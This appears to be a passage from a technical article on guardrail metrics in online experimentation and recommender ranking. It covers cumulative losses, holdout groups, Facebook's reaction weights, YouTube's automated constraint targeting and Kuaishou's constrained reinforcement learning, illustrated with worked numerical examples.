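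Even if each team tests honestly, many small permitted losses can add up. Microsoft expects most new features to slow a page slightly, and it generally blocks only large slowdowns. If 20 launches each lower a guardrail metric by 0.3%, well within a 1% margin, the metric falls by about 5.8% in total (1 − 0.997²⁰).

Spotify's stricter rule would slow this process but not stop it. With a margin of 1%, a standard error of 0.3% and both tests at the 5% level, a change that truly lowers the metric by 0.3% would pass about three times out of four. Each new A/B test also compares the change with the current version, which already contains the earlier losses, so the level the guardrail protects keeps falling.

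### Cumulative budgets and holdout groups

A company could set a cumulative budget that limits the total loss on a guardrail over a period such as a quarter. With a budget of 1%, three launches that each worsened the guardrail by 0.3% would use up nearly all of it, and the next team would have to find an improvement elsewhere or wait. This would give teams a reason to care about losses that are small enough to pass individually.

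But a company that adds up its test results will probably underestimate the total loss, because changes pass partly because chance made their losses look smaller than they were. In the example with a standard error of 0.3%, the changes that pass have an average measured loss of about 0.17%, although the true loss from each is 0.3%. After 20 launches, the company would have recorded a total loss of about 3.4% instead of 5.8%.

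A long-term holdout group measures the combined effect of the launches directly. The company withholds all of them from a small share of users for several months, then compares those users with everyone else. The combined effect is also much easier to detect than the individual ones. The number of users a test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting a loss of 5.8% takes less than 1/370 as many users as detecting a loss of 0.3%. A chatbot company could do this by keeping a small group on an old version of its model while it retrains everyone else's.

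While a holdout runs, engineers have to maintain the old version, and the company withholds improvements from some users. The comparison also doesn't show which launch caused a loss. *SQR* (2018), a paper on how to release changes gradually, warns that many companies leave long-term holdouts running and eventually end them without learning anything. It recommends them only when a company has a clear question, such as whether users will respond differently over time.

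Sigerson and colleagues report that effects rarely change direction in the long run. In 200 Netflix tests, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. The specialists named content quality as one of the main exceptions, along with pricing and aggressive attempts to make money from games. Short tests are therefore less reliable for guardrails on content quality than for most others.

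Holdouts also help check proxies. One participant in the specialists' discussions described how a team might learn from past experiments that activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60, and then send users a notification every 7 days. The short-term measure would rise but no longer predict the long-term one.

### Incentives to run noisy tests

Some of these failures come from how companies reward teams. If a team gets credit for the measured gains of its launches, it benefits from lucky results as well as real improvements. It can get more credit from luck by splitting the same number of users among more tests. For a team whose ideas have no real effect, running four tests instead of one doubles the standard error of each result and produces four times as many results, so the expected credit from luck is eight times as large.

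*Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026) studies a busy part of Amazon's service where teams tried to raise one metric while protecting another. In 2024 its managers began to shrink each estimated effect towards the average effect of past changes, with noisier estimates shrunk more. Suppose true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5%. A measured gain of 3% would count as 1.5% if its standard error were 0.5%, but as only 0.6% if the standard error were 1%. This stops teams from gaining credit simply by making their tests noisier.

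After the change, the number of tests fell by about 15%, and their standard errors for both metrics fell by more than 30%. Launches fell by more than half, yet Kessler estimates that the value of testing rose by about 60%. The managers changed the launch criteria at the same time, so the new scoring may not explain all of these changes. In another part of Amazon that kept the old scoring, the number of tests rose and their precision barely changed.

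Stricter significance thresholds may not solve the problem. Soumalias, Mudd and Zaidi, who work at Meta, prove in *Incentive Alignment in Online Experimentation* (2026) that for any fixed threshold, there are cases where a self-interested team produces no value although a better choice of tests would produce arbitrarily large value. That is the worst case. In their simulations, such teams lost 7.4% of the achievable value when they knew the true effects in advance, and 42.1% when their expectations were imperfect. They propose using one group of users to decide whether to launch a change and a separate group to decide how much credit the team gets. With a fifth of users in the second group, the losses fell to 1.0% and 11.6%.

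Both papers are about credit for gains, but the incentives they describe also weaken guardrails. A reviewer who sees an exaggerated gain is more willing to accept a loss elsewhere, and a noisy test makes that loss harder to detect. Kessler expects the problem to grow as AI makes tests cheaper.

### Interference between users

A/B test results can also be wrong because users affect one another. Suppose a ride-hailing company pays drivers extra to work in certain areas. Some drivers will leave neighbouring areas to work there, so riders in the areas they leave may wait longer. Total trips can rise while service gets worse in places where it was already poor. The harm depends on how many neighbouring areas are included in the scheme, so a test that pays drivers in a few random areas may reveal little about the effects of a launch across a whole cluster.

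*Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) studied this problem in a simulation based on 3.1 million trips in New York. The simulation divided the city into 232 zones, and its guardrail limited the loss of trips in the 46 zones with the longest waits. Even after six months of simulated tests, the data contained direct evidence about only 17% to 19% of the plans under consideration. The company had to estimate the effects of the rest from similar situations.

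The method calculates how wrong such an estimate could be and subtracts that amount, along with an allowance for chance, before checking the guardrail. If no plan passes and is also predicted to bring a gain, the company changes nothing. In a scenario where only the 46 protected zones could lose trips to their neighbours, a simple rule that took the estimates at face value broke the guardrail in 16% of the plans it selected, compared with 0.06% for the new method. But the new method selected no plan about a quarter of the time, and its average gain was 176 trips per half-hour, compared with 307 for the simple rule.

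The protection also depends on knowing which zones affect which others. The method assumed that only a zone's immediate neighbours affect it. When the effects instead spread further and weakened with distance, 8% of the selected plans broke the guardrail. When the effects followed the flow of trips between zones, more than half did. The trip data were real but the effects of the payments were simulated, so these rates may not apply to an actual company.

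### Facebook's reaction weights

Interference is hard to avoid on a social network, where changing what one person sees affects what others write. Facebook changed its News Feed in January 2018 to encourage what it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to improve people's well-being by helping them interact with friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) cites internal documents showing that the company was also worried about a decline in comments, likes and shares.

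Facebook measured success with a point system, and ranked posts to encourage as many of these interactions as possible.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or share without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or share | 30 |

Under this system, a post with 100 likes scored 100 points, and so did one with 10 likes, six angry reactions and two significant comments. Facebook then adjusted the points according to the relationship between the people involved.

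The change slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Publishers and politicians also adapted to the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative as a result. An A/B test of the ranking would have been a poor way to detect this shift, because a party writes the same posts for users in both groups.

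Facebook lowered the weight of the angry reaction in stages. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook's ranking counted every emoji reaction as five likes from 2017 and as four from 2018. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts containing misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. Employees proposed lower weights several times, but managers did not adopt them worldwide. In 2020, Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero.

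After the last cut, the data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, graphic violence and disturbing content, and that their activity did not change. Facebook had therefore kept a positive weight on the angry reaction for years even though, on this evidence, removing it did not reduce activity. The article doesn't say how large the improvements were, and Facebook adjusted other weights at about the same time, so this cut may not account for all of them. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to how the article tells the story, and presents the original weights as a decision that engineers had to make about new, unfamiliar signals.

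Merrill and Oremus also describe a safeguard that failed because it worked like a weighted term. When Facebook's systems classified a post as harmful, they could cut its ranking score in half. The average post scored a few hundred points, so this was usually enough to push it far down the feed. But scores had no upper limit, and a few posts reached as much as a billion, which kept them at the top even after their scores were halved. A rule that kept posts classified as harmful out of the top positions, whatever their score, would have avoided this problem.

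### Engagement as the guardrail

Facebook also used engagement to limit changes meant to reduce harm. Its ranking favoured posts that were likely to be shared or commented on as they passed through long chains of users. In spring 2020, the company removed this boost for posts about politics and health after early tests showed that doing so reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was a "material tradeoff with MSI impact".

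The same metric was both the target of the ranking system and the guardrail on attempts to fix that system. The memo, as Hagey and Horwitz quote it, gives no margin, so it is unclear how large a loss would have counted as material.

Facebook disputed the broader criticism. Its spokesman Andy Stone said political divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people exploit any system that optimises something, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said the disadvantages of relying on engagement for such subjects outweighed the benefits.

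In a short test, an engagement guardrail could block changes that would eventually increase engagement. Facebook had a holdout group whose feeds used fewer of its content-quality measures, including those against clickbait. According to Sigerson and colleagues, after one month these users were more active than other users by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active. A team that proposed the same quality measures and tested them for a month would have seen activity fall, and a strict guardrail on activity would have stopped the launch.

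Guardrails also tend to protect whichever version a company already has, even when they sound reasonable. Suppose one version of a feed produces 100 interactions and 50 views of misinformation per user, and another produces 98 and 40. A company that uses the first version might try to reduce misinformation while allowing interactions to fall by no more than 1%. It would reject the second version, which lowers them by 2%. A company that uses the second version might try to raise interactions while allowing views of misinformation to rise by no more than 5%. It would reject the first version, which raises them by 25%.

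The chatbot company faces the same choice before training. If it aims for thumbs-up ratings and sets a floor of 78% on corrections, it gets the moderate version from the earlier example, with 11% thumbs-up and 79% on corrections. If it aims for corrections and requires only that ratings not fall below their current level, it keeps the current version, with 10% and 80%. The data are the same in both cases, so the company cannot use them to decide which metric should be the target.

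## YouTube's automatic enforcement of guardrails in ranking

YouTube can keep a guardrail metric close to its floor by adjusting how it ranks videos, without waiting for a reviewer to notice a fall. Engineers at Google, which owns YouTube, described the system, Automated Constraint Targeting (ACT), in September 2025. A team sets a floor for each guardrail, and ACT searches for the smallest weights in the ranking formula that keep every guardrail above its floor. It repeats the search regularly, for example every day, because the models and users' behaviour change.

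ACT changes how the ranking formula combines predictions of what users will do, without retraining the models that make those predictions. Because it controls only a few weights, its task is easier than constraining the training of a chatbot, but ACT has been tested on live traffic.

### YouTube's target metric

YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012 because a click doesn't show whether a video matches its title. YouTube says views immediately fell by 20%, but it accepted the drop because it believed viewers would get more value. A strict guardrail on views would have blocked the change.

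YouTube now also asks users to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most people don't answer, so a model predicts the missing ratings. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied a Google platform where only about 2% of users responded to such surveys. They trained a recommender on one model's predicted ratings and used a separate, differently designed model to measure satisfaction in A/B tests. They kept the two models separate for technical reasons, but this also helps because a recommender that exploits errors in the first model will not necessarily score well on the second.

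### Why fixed weights stop working

YouTube's ranking formula multiplies each secondary prediction by a weight and adds it to the prediction for the target metric. The engineers do not name the guardrails that ACT protects, so suppose that one of them is likes. The formula might then be:

score = predicted satisfied minutes + w × predicted chance of a like

In this example, a video's score is its predicted watch time in minutes plus w times its predicted chance of a like. Video A is predicted to get 6 minutes and has a 2% chance of a like, while video B is predicted to get 5 minutes and has a 10% chance. A ranks higher when w = 0, but when w = 20, A scores 6.4 and B scores 7, so B ranks higher. A team could try different values of w until users give enough likes, and then keep that value.

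Now suppose engineers replace the prediction model with one that halves the predicted chance of a like for every video. With w still at 20, A scores 6.2 and B scores 6, so A moves back to the top. The same weight now has half its former effect, even though nobody decided that likes should matter less.

In *Learned Ranking Function*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024) describe ACT's forerunner, which ran on YouTube's watch page, home page and Shorts. They first launched it with fixed weights, and often had to search for new ones after adding a feature or changing the model's architecture. With fixed weights, one architecture change moved a secondary metric by 13.15%. After they began to update the weights automatically, the same change moved it by 1.46%, which they considered small for that metric.

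During training, the Learned Ranking Function recalculates its weights to change the ranking score as little as possible while keeping the score's correlation with each secondary metric above a set level. Engineers can solve for the weight exactly when there is only one secondary metric, but apply the constraints one after another when there are more.

A minimum correlation is hard to set because correlation measures how well the ranking orders videos by an outcome, not how much of that outcome users get. A team that will accept at most a 1% drop in likes cannot work out the correlation it needs from that limit alone. Wu and colleagues tuned these settings in live experiments.

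### How ACT chooses the weights

ACT instead estimates the guardrail metric itself for each candidate set of weights. Ordinary viewing records are not reliable enough for this, because they mostly cover videos that the current formula already ranks highly, and users click more on whatever is near the top. YouTube therefore shows randomly chosen pairs of videos to a small share of its traffic. The design comes from *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a Google study of whether recommenders rank some groups' content unfairly low. The researchers drew two items at random from the relevant candidates and placed them second and third in the list, in random order.

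With these records, ACT can test a set of weights without showing anything new to users:

1. It applies the weights to each pair and finds which video would rank higher.
2. It looks up how users responded to these winners and averages the results to estimate each guardrail metric.
3. It repeats this for a grid of possible weights and keeps the smallest ones that meet every floor.

Suppose the floor is 40 likes per 1,000 winners. The table continues the earlier example with invented figures for the old prediction model and the new one, which halves every predicted chance of a like.

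| Weight on likes | Likes per 1,000, old model | Likes per 1,000, new model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 10 | 39 | 38 |
| 20 | 41 | 39 |
| 40 | 43 | 41 |

ACT would set the weight to 20 for the old model. That weight no longer meets the floor with the new model, so the next search would raise it to 40. The new model with a weight of 40 ranks every pair exactly as the old one did with 20, so the target metric does not fall. Other model changes, however, can mean that meeting a floor lowers the target metric more. ACT favors small weights to limit that loss.

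A grid search is practical here because there are few weights and each trial only re-ranks stored pairs. Three weights with ten values each give 1,000 combinations. Some other recommenders treat a user's visit as a sequence of decisions and adjust the weights gradually with Lagrange multipliers.

Users who see random pairs get some recommendations that the system would normally have ranked lower. Random pairs also provide little data on rare outcomes. At 40 likes per 1,000, an estimate from 100,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.6 likes, or 1.5% of the metric, which is too large to check a 1% margin. Comparing two sets of weights on the same pairs is more precise because pairs on which both sets agree cancel out.

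### The live comparison

To test ACT, the engineers deliberately changed a model to harm one guardrail metric and ran it on live traffic. The metric fell by 13.40% with the old fixed weight and by 2.25% with the constraint, about one-sixth as much.

The remaining loss of 2.25% is substantial, almost three times the change of about 0.8% that a routine retraining of the model causes in this metric. ACT did not fully meet the floor set for it, and a launch gate with a 1% margin would still have blocked the model.

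The harm was artificial, but its size was realistic, since an ordinary architecture change had moved a metric by 13.15% a year earlier. A bigger limitation is that ACT was compared with a weight nobody had adjusted, whereas YouTube's engineers used to search for new weights after a change like this. The test therefore shows that recalculating the weights is much better than leaving them alone, but not that ACT finds better weights than an engineer would, although it is certainly less work.

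The engineers also do not report what happened to the target metric. ACT may have recovered most of the loss while barely reducing user satisfaction, or it may have reduced satisfaction more than a product team would accept. This is the most important missing number for a company deciding between a constraint and a weighted term.

A second test, on a different guardrail, is harder to interpret. The engineers describe the altered model as one that decreases the metric, but the reported changes are both positive, at +0.39% with the fixed weight and +0.03% with the constraint. If the description is wrong and the signs are right, ACT removed a small gain, as a search for the smallest weights would tend to do. When a metric is well above its floor, ACT can lower the weight to benefit the target metric, so the guardrail may fall towards its floor.

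### Errors in the offline estimates

ACT can only be as accurate as its estimates from stored pairs. The engineers compared these estimates with the live results of 100 past tests and found a correlation of 0.82, so the estimates account for about two-thirds of the variation in live results (0.82² ≈ 0.67).

A high correlation also does not rule out a consistent error. If every estimated loss were half the true one, the correlation would be perfect, yet ACT would keep choosing weights that were too small. Such an error could explain why the metric in the first test recovered only partly, but the published results don't show whether it does.

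ACT would cause some breaches even if its estimates were unbiased. It favors the smallest weights that pass, so the estimated result tends to be only just above the floor. If the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the true value will be below the floor almost half the time. ACT could avoid this by applying a non-inferiority test like Spotify's to its estimates. With a standard error of 0.5%, the estimate would have to be about 0.8% above the floor, which would require larger weights and probably reduce the target metric.

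Researchers at the short-video company ShareChat have taken a similar precaution with the target metric. In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) choose the ranking weights that maximize a pessimistic lower bound on a long-term goal such as retention, rather than the best estimate of it. They warn that the usual formulas for such bounds are not cautious enough and propose a correction.

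Offline and live results can differ far more than they did at YouTube. The online shopping company Shopee runs a system that searches for new ranking weights every few hours and checks its constraints offline. *Let the Agent Steer* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one round, the system's offline measure for sales rose by 18.2% while the value of actual sales fell by 3.6%. An offline constraint was meant to protect advertising revenue, but live advertising revenue fell in four of the six reported rounds, by as much as 9.4%, and a measure of the value advertisers received fell in five.

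Each round used only about three and a half hours of data, so some of these movements may be noise. Shopee's offline measure is also weaker than YouTube's. It calculates how much each factor, such as predicted sales, influences the order of the products, whereas ACT uses recorded responses from users who saw both videos. Shopee tries to correct for this weakness by comparing its predictions with live results after every round. It also raises the penalty for a broken constraint by about 28%, and lowers it by about 8% when the constraint holds. YouTube recalculates ACT regularly, which keeps its data up to date, but a consistent error in the estimates would remain unless the engineers compared them with live results.

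### Guardrails for automated engineers

Automatic enforcement becomes more useful as the number of model changes grows. Three of the engineers behind ACT have since worked on a system in which AI agents propose changes to YouTube's recommender, write the code and run the experiments. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents run around 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for human engineers. Some of the agents' changes rewrite the reward that the ranking model trains on, for example by adding a signal of whether the user is actively engaging with the site. Any such change could make the existing weights outdated.

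The guardrails in this system are much less strict than ACT's constraints. They are instructions in the prompt of the agent that chooses which changes to test live, such as to keep a certain metric from rising by more than 1%. The agent takes these instructions into account when it ranks the candidates, and people review the metrics afterwards, but the instructions don't force a model to meet the limit. Wang and colleagues report how nine of the agents' changes affected two target metrics, but give no results for guardrails.

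### Metrics that need a score for each video

ACT works only for metrics that it can score one video at a time. YouTube's limit on what it calls borderline content, such as conspiracy theories that don't quite break its rules, qualifies. YouTube aims for recommendations of such videos to account for less than 0.5% of all views. Human evaluators judge a sample of videos, and a model trained on their judgments classifies the rest. An ACT-style search could then count how many of the winning videos are borderline, although it would miss any that the model misclassified.

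Retention does not fit, because a user's decision to come back next month depends on many videos and many other things. The variety of a whole page of recommendations does not fit either, because no single pair can show it.

A guardrail measured on only one page may miss harm elsewhere on the site. Wu and colleagues tested a ranking formula that ignored the value of users leaving the watch page without clicking, for instance because they later find something on the home page. The satisfaction metric for watch-page recommendations rose by 0.2%, but the metric for the whole of YouTube fell by 0.46%.

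A chatbot company could use ACT's method to choose between replies a model has already written. It could show users random pairs, record which replies corrected a factual mistake, and search for the smallest weight on corrections that kept the correction rate above 78%. Training is harder to constrain this way. YouTube's formula can only reorder existing videos, so random pairs represent its options fairly well, and with only a handful of weights, there is little room for tuning to exploit errors in the estimates. A language model learns to write replies that were not in any earlier pair, so the company would need to judge those replies to know whether the guardrail still held.

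## Kuaishou's use of constrained reinforcement learning

ACT adjusts a few weights in a ranking formula, whereas engineers at Kuaishou, the short-video company behind AgentX, applied constraints while training the model that chooses videos. In 2022 and 2023 they published a method that maximises watch time while limiting any drop in likes, follows, comments and shares. The method is a form of constrained reinforcement learning, which optimises a target while keeping the average of one or more other quantities within limits.

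### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a constrained Markov decision process. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, apply it to a session in which a user watches one video after another:

- The state, s, is what the system knows about the user and the available videos.
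- The action, a, is the video it shows next. The user's next state depends only on the current state and this action, apart from chance.
- The rewards, r₁ to rₘ, are the user's responses. Here r₁ is the target, seconds watched, and each of the others might be 1 for a like or a comment and 0 for none.
- The discount factor, γᵢ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. At 0.95, a reward ten videos later counts for 60% of an immediate one.
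- The floor, Cᵢ, is the lowest acceptable total for response i.

A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of showing video a in state s. If Jᵢ(π) is the expected discounted total of response i under that policy, the problem is:

maximise J₁(π), subject to Jᵢ(π) ≥ Cᵢ for every i from 2 to m

Many algorithms solve this by combining the target and the constraints into one expression, the Lagrangian:

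L(π, λ) = J₁(π) + λ₂ × (J₂(π) − C₂) + … + λₘ × (Jₘ(π) − Cₘ)

Each λᵢ is a Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable weight on constraint i. The bracket beside it is the amount by which the policy exceeds the floor, and is negative if the policy falls short. Training alternates between two steps. The first changes the policy to raise L while the multipliers stay fixed. The second updates each multiplier:

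λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η × (Cᵢ − Jᵢ(π)))

The step size, η, controls how fast the multiplier moves. The multiplier rises when users give too few likes, which makes likes count for more in the next policy step, and falls when they give more than enough. It cannot fall below zero, since a negative multiplier would penalise the policy for exceeding the floor. *LWGR* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, uses the same update with the sign reversed, because its constraint keeps a cost below a ceiling.

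### A fixed weight and a constraint compared

Suppose a company can rank videos with policy A or policy B. Users watch longer under B but like fewer videos. The example ignores discounting to keep the arithmetic simple. The last column is the seconds watched per view plus 11 times the likes per 100 views.

| Option | Seconds watched per view | Likes per 100 views | Score at a weight of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
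| A only | 50 | 4.0 | 94.0 |
| B only | 60 | 3.0 | 93.0 |
| B for 20% of views | 52 | 3.8 | 93.8 |
| B only, after retraining | 65 | 3.0 | 98.0 |
| B for 20% of views, after retraining | 53 | 3.8 | 94.8 |

With a floor of 3.8 likes, the company can use B for up to 20% of views, which gives an average watch time of 52 seconds. The matching multiplier is 10 seconds per like. Switching from A to B gains 10 seconds and loses one like per 100 views, so the two policies score the same at that weight. A scores higher at any weight above 10, and B at any weight below it. With a fixed weight of 11, the company would therefore use only A, which meets the floor but gives two seconds less watch time than the floor allows.

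If retraining raises B's watch time to 65 seconds, a model with the same weight of 11 picks only B, and likes fall to 3.0, well below the floor. With the constraint, B's share stays at 20%, because picking B loses as many likes as before. Average watch time rises to 53 seconds, and the multiplier rises to 15.

The multiplier update can find the 20% without anyone calculating it. With the original figures, if the multiplier starts at 0 and η is 5, the first policy step picks B, which falls 0.8 likes short of the floor, so the multiplier rises by 4. After three such rounds it is 12, and the next step picks A. A exceeds the floor by 0.2 likes, so the multiplier falls by 1 per round until the policy step picks B again. Each round of B adds 4 and each round of A subtracts 1, so over time the algorithm uses B in one round out of five.

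This mix exists only as an average over rounds. If the company stopped training and released the latest model, that model would be either A or B. To get the mix, the company would have to keep both and alternate between them, or train a single policy that can shift gradually from one to the other.

The floor also holds only on average across users, not for each user. The company could show B in a random fifth of everyone's views, or show B all the time to the same fifth of users. Both give 3.8 likes per 100 views overall, but in the second case those users always get the recommendations that people like less.

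*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem at Pinterest. Engineers added a negative reward to training, using the same one-second threshold for every user. Overall home feed metrics improved, but longer measurement showed negative trends in retention and engagement among users outside the core group. Separate floors for different groups would help, but each floor needs its own multiplier and enough data to estimate whether the policy meets it.

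### Why Kuaishou changed the standard method

Kuaishou made watch time the target for a commercial reason. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022) argued that platforms compete for users' limited attention, whereas a user who comments on one platform can still comment on another. They therefore considered mild losses in comments, shares and downloads acceptable, but did not say how large a mild loss could be.

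Standard constrained methods did poorly for two reasons, according to the 2023 paper. The first is that watch time is available for every view but the other signals are rare. In a public dataset of 68 million Kuaishou views, users clicked on 37.7% of videos, liked 1.61%, commented on 0.24% and marked 0.048% with "hate", a button for videos they don't want to see. Corrections would be similarly rare for a chatbot company if few conversations contained a factual mistake.

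An actor-critic method trains one model, the actor, to choose videos and another, the critic, to predict the total future reward. If a single critic predicts the sum of all responses, the many seconds of watch time can outweigh the occasional comment. Kuaishou therefore trained a separate critic for each type of response. In a one-day test, the separate critics' predictions correlated better than a joint critic's with actual watch time (by 0.19%) and interactions (by 0.14%). Cai and colleagues consider a gain of 0.1% significant, but the test is weak evidence that the joint critic was a serious problem.

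The second reason is the number of multipliers. Cai and colleagues treat each one as a setting whose value engineers have to search for, and every trial needs a full training run. Testing every combination of ten values for each of four signals would take 10,000 runs. This is a strong argument against fixed weights, but it applies less to the multiplier update above, which adjusts all the multipliers during a single run. Adjusting several multipliers at once may still make training slow or unstable.

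### The two-stage method

Kuaishou's alternative replaces floors on the secondary signals with limits on how far the policy may move:

1. Engineers train a separate policy for each secondary signal. One policy tries only to get likes, another only to get comments, and so on.
2. They then train the main policy to increase watch time while its choices stay close to those of the first-stage policies.

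The second stage solves this problem:

maximise the expected value of A₁, subject to D(π‖πᵢ) ≤ εᵢ for every i from 2 to m

A₁, the advantage, is how much more watch time a video should bring than the policy's average choice in the same state. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. πᵢ is the first-stage policy for signal i, and εᵢ is the largest divergence allowed.

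With only one secondary signal, the solution is:

π*(a|s) ∝ π₂(a|s) × exp(A₁ / λ)

The system starts from the probability that the first-stage policy would show a video, and raises it if the video is expected to bring more watch time. The sign ∝ means the results are then scaled to add up to 1. A larger λ gives watch time less influence. With several signals, a weighted geometric average of the first-stage policies replaces π₂.

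Suppose the first-stage policy for likes picks a type A video 90% of the time and a type B video 10% of the time, with the same likes per 100 views as in the earlier example.

| λ | Extra watch time from B | Share of B | Likes per 100 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 seconds | 15% | 3.85 |
| 10 | 10 seconds | 23% | 3.77 |
| 10 | 15 seconds | 33% | 3.67 |

When B's advantage grows from 10 to 15 seconds, likes fall from 3.77 to 3.67, a much smaller drop than the one from 4.0 to 3.0 under the fixed weight of 11. But the formula doesn't include the floor of 3.8, so nothing brings likes back up to that level.

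Keeping a policy close to one that gets many likes is therefore different from setting an explicit minimum like rate. Engineers could in principle derive a minimum from a limit on divergence, but the mathematical guarantee is very loose for rare signals. For a single view, a divergence of 0.02 guarantees only that the two policies' like rates differ by no more than 10 likes per 100 views, and users in Kuaishou's dataset liked fewer than two videos in 100.

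Kuaishou did not strictly enforce the closeness limits either. Cai and colleagues used the same λ for every signal and tested five values from 0.1 down to 0.00001. As expected, watch time fell as λ rose. Interactions were best at 0.0001 and worse at both extremes. The method is therefore closer to a weighted term than to a training constraint, although the weight applies to a difference between policies rather than to the number of likes.

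It does have a practical advantage. As soon as the main policy makes its choices, the algorithm can calculate how much they differ from another policy's. To check a floor on comments, it would have to wait for users to respond and then average over thousands of views.

### Results on recorded and live traffic

On the public dataset, Cai and colleagues estimated how each policy would have performed by reweighting recorded views. For example, a view counts twice if the new policy would be twice as likely as the original recommender to show that video. The weights are capped. The table shows changes relative to a model that imitates the recorded recommendations.

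| Method | Watch time | Likes | Comments | "Hate" responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward | +1.70% | +12.57% | +12.5% | +28.1% |
| Combined reward, separate critics | +1.14% | +11.04% | +5.83% | −8.49% |
| Two-stage method | +2.23% | +18.80% | +15.6% | −18.83% |

The combined reward comes from an earlier constrained method and adds each secondary signal, scaled by a multiplier, to watch time. "Hate" responses rose with the combined reward but fell with separate critics, which supports Kuaishou's explanation about rare signals. However, separate critics produced smaller gains on everything else, so they were not a clear improvement.

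The two-stage method did best on all four measures, but the size of its gains depended on how the researchers calculated them. Under a second scoring formula, which rewards a policy for ranking well-received videos near the top, watch time improved by 0.39% and likes by 1.88%. In a test on hotel reviews, the method tied with the separate-critics baseline at 3.99 on the overall rating, which was the target metric, and scored higher on five of the seven secondary ratings.

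For the live test, Kuaishou randomly assigned users to the methods. It trained the models for a couple of days, then measured their performance for one day against the platform's default ranking model.

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| First stage only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
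| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

According to Cai and colleagues, changes of 0.1% in watch time and 1% in interactions are statistically significant at this scale. By that standard, the two-stage method improved watch time, shares and downloads. The second stage increased watch time but lost some of the first stage's gain in shares, a tradeoff its designers intended.

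Comments fell under every method, which Cai and colleagues attribute to a natural trade-off with watch time. The design of the live test may also have contributed, because it combined shares, downloads and comments into a single interaction reward, which let a policy offset lost comments with extra shares. The combined reward also left the test with only one secondary policy, so it did not show whether the method can balance several.

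The fall of 0.619% is too small to be statistically significant, and Kuaishou released the method to all users. But the result would fail a strict guardrail, such as Spotify's non-inferiority test with a 1% margin. If a change of 1% is only just significant, the standard error is about 0.5%, and the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is about −1.5%, which is beyond the margin.

The comparison also provides little evidence about the multiplier update. Cai and colleagues report no floors for the combined-reward baseline and describe its live reward as watch time plus λ times interactions. If λ stayed fixed, the two-stage method beat a fixed weighted sum, and they did not test it against an algorithm that adjusts λ to meet a floor.

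### Training on retention

Kuaishou valued watch time partly because it correlates with the number of people who use the app each day. Another team trained a policy directly on users' return visits. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes this policy, which sets eight ranking weights for predictions such as watch time, likes and comments each time a user requests more videos. ACT also sets ranking weights, but this policy can choose different ones for each user and request. It is trained mainly to shorten the time between sessions.

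Return times are hard to learn from because they arrive hours or days late, and only once per session. The team dealt with the delay in several ways:

- The algorithm does not discount the return time within a session, so early recommendations get as much credit for it as late ones.
- The policy also receives immediate rewards for watch time and interactions, which usually go along with faster returns, and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.
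- A separate critic predicts the immediate rewards, so that they interfere less with the prediction of return times.
- The algorithm is designed to give less weight to old records in which the policy at the time behaved very differently from the current one.

Return times are also noisy, since people may stay away because of work or a holiday. To reduce the noise, the team divides each actual return time by a predicted one. To get the prediction, a model estimates the probability that the user will take longer than a cutoff time to return, and the team multiplies that probability by the cutoff. The cutoff is set so that users return within it after 60% of sessions.

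Suppose the set time is 10 hours. A frequent user has an 80% chance of returning within it, so the predicted return time is 0.2 × 10, or 2 hours. An occasional user has a 20% chance, so the prediction is 8 hours. If the frequent user returns after 3 hours and the occasional user after 8, the ratios of actual to predicted time are 1.5 and 1. The frequent user came back sooner than the occasional user, but later than predicted, so the algorithm treats the frequent user's session as the worse one. It caps the ratio at 3 so that a user who goes on holiday for two weeks does not dominate the training.

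Very active users could still dominate because they produce many more sessions, so the team trained separate policies for users with high and low activity.

In a simulation built from the public dataset, the method cut the average return time to 1.89 days, compared with 2.04 for a standard search for ranking weights. A live test compared the same two approaches for more than 100 days. With the method, users opened the app 0.45% more often and the number of daily users rose by 0.2%. The share who returned after one day rose by 0.053%, and the share who returned after seven days rose by 0.063%. Cai and colleagues consider a 0.01% retention gain significant.

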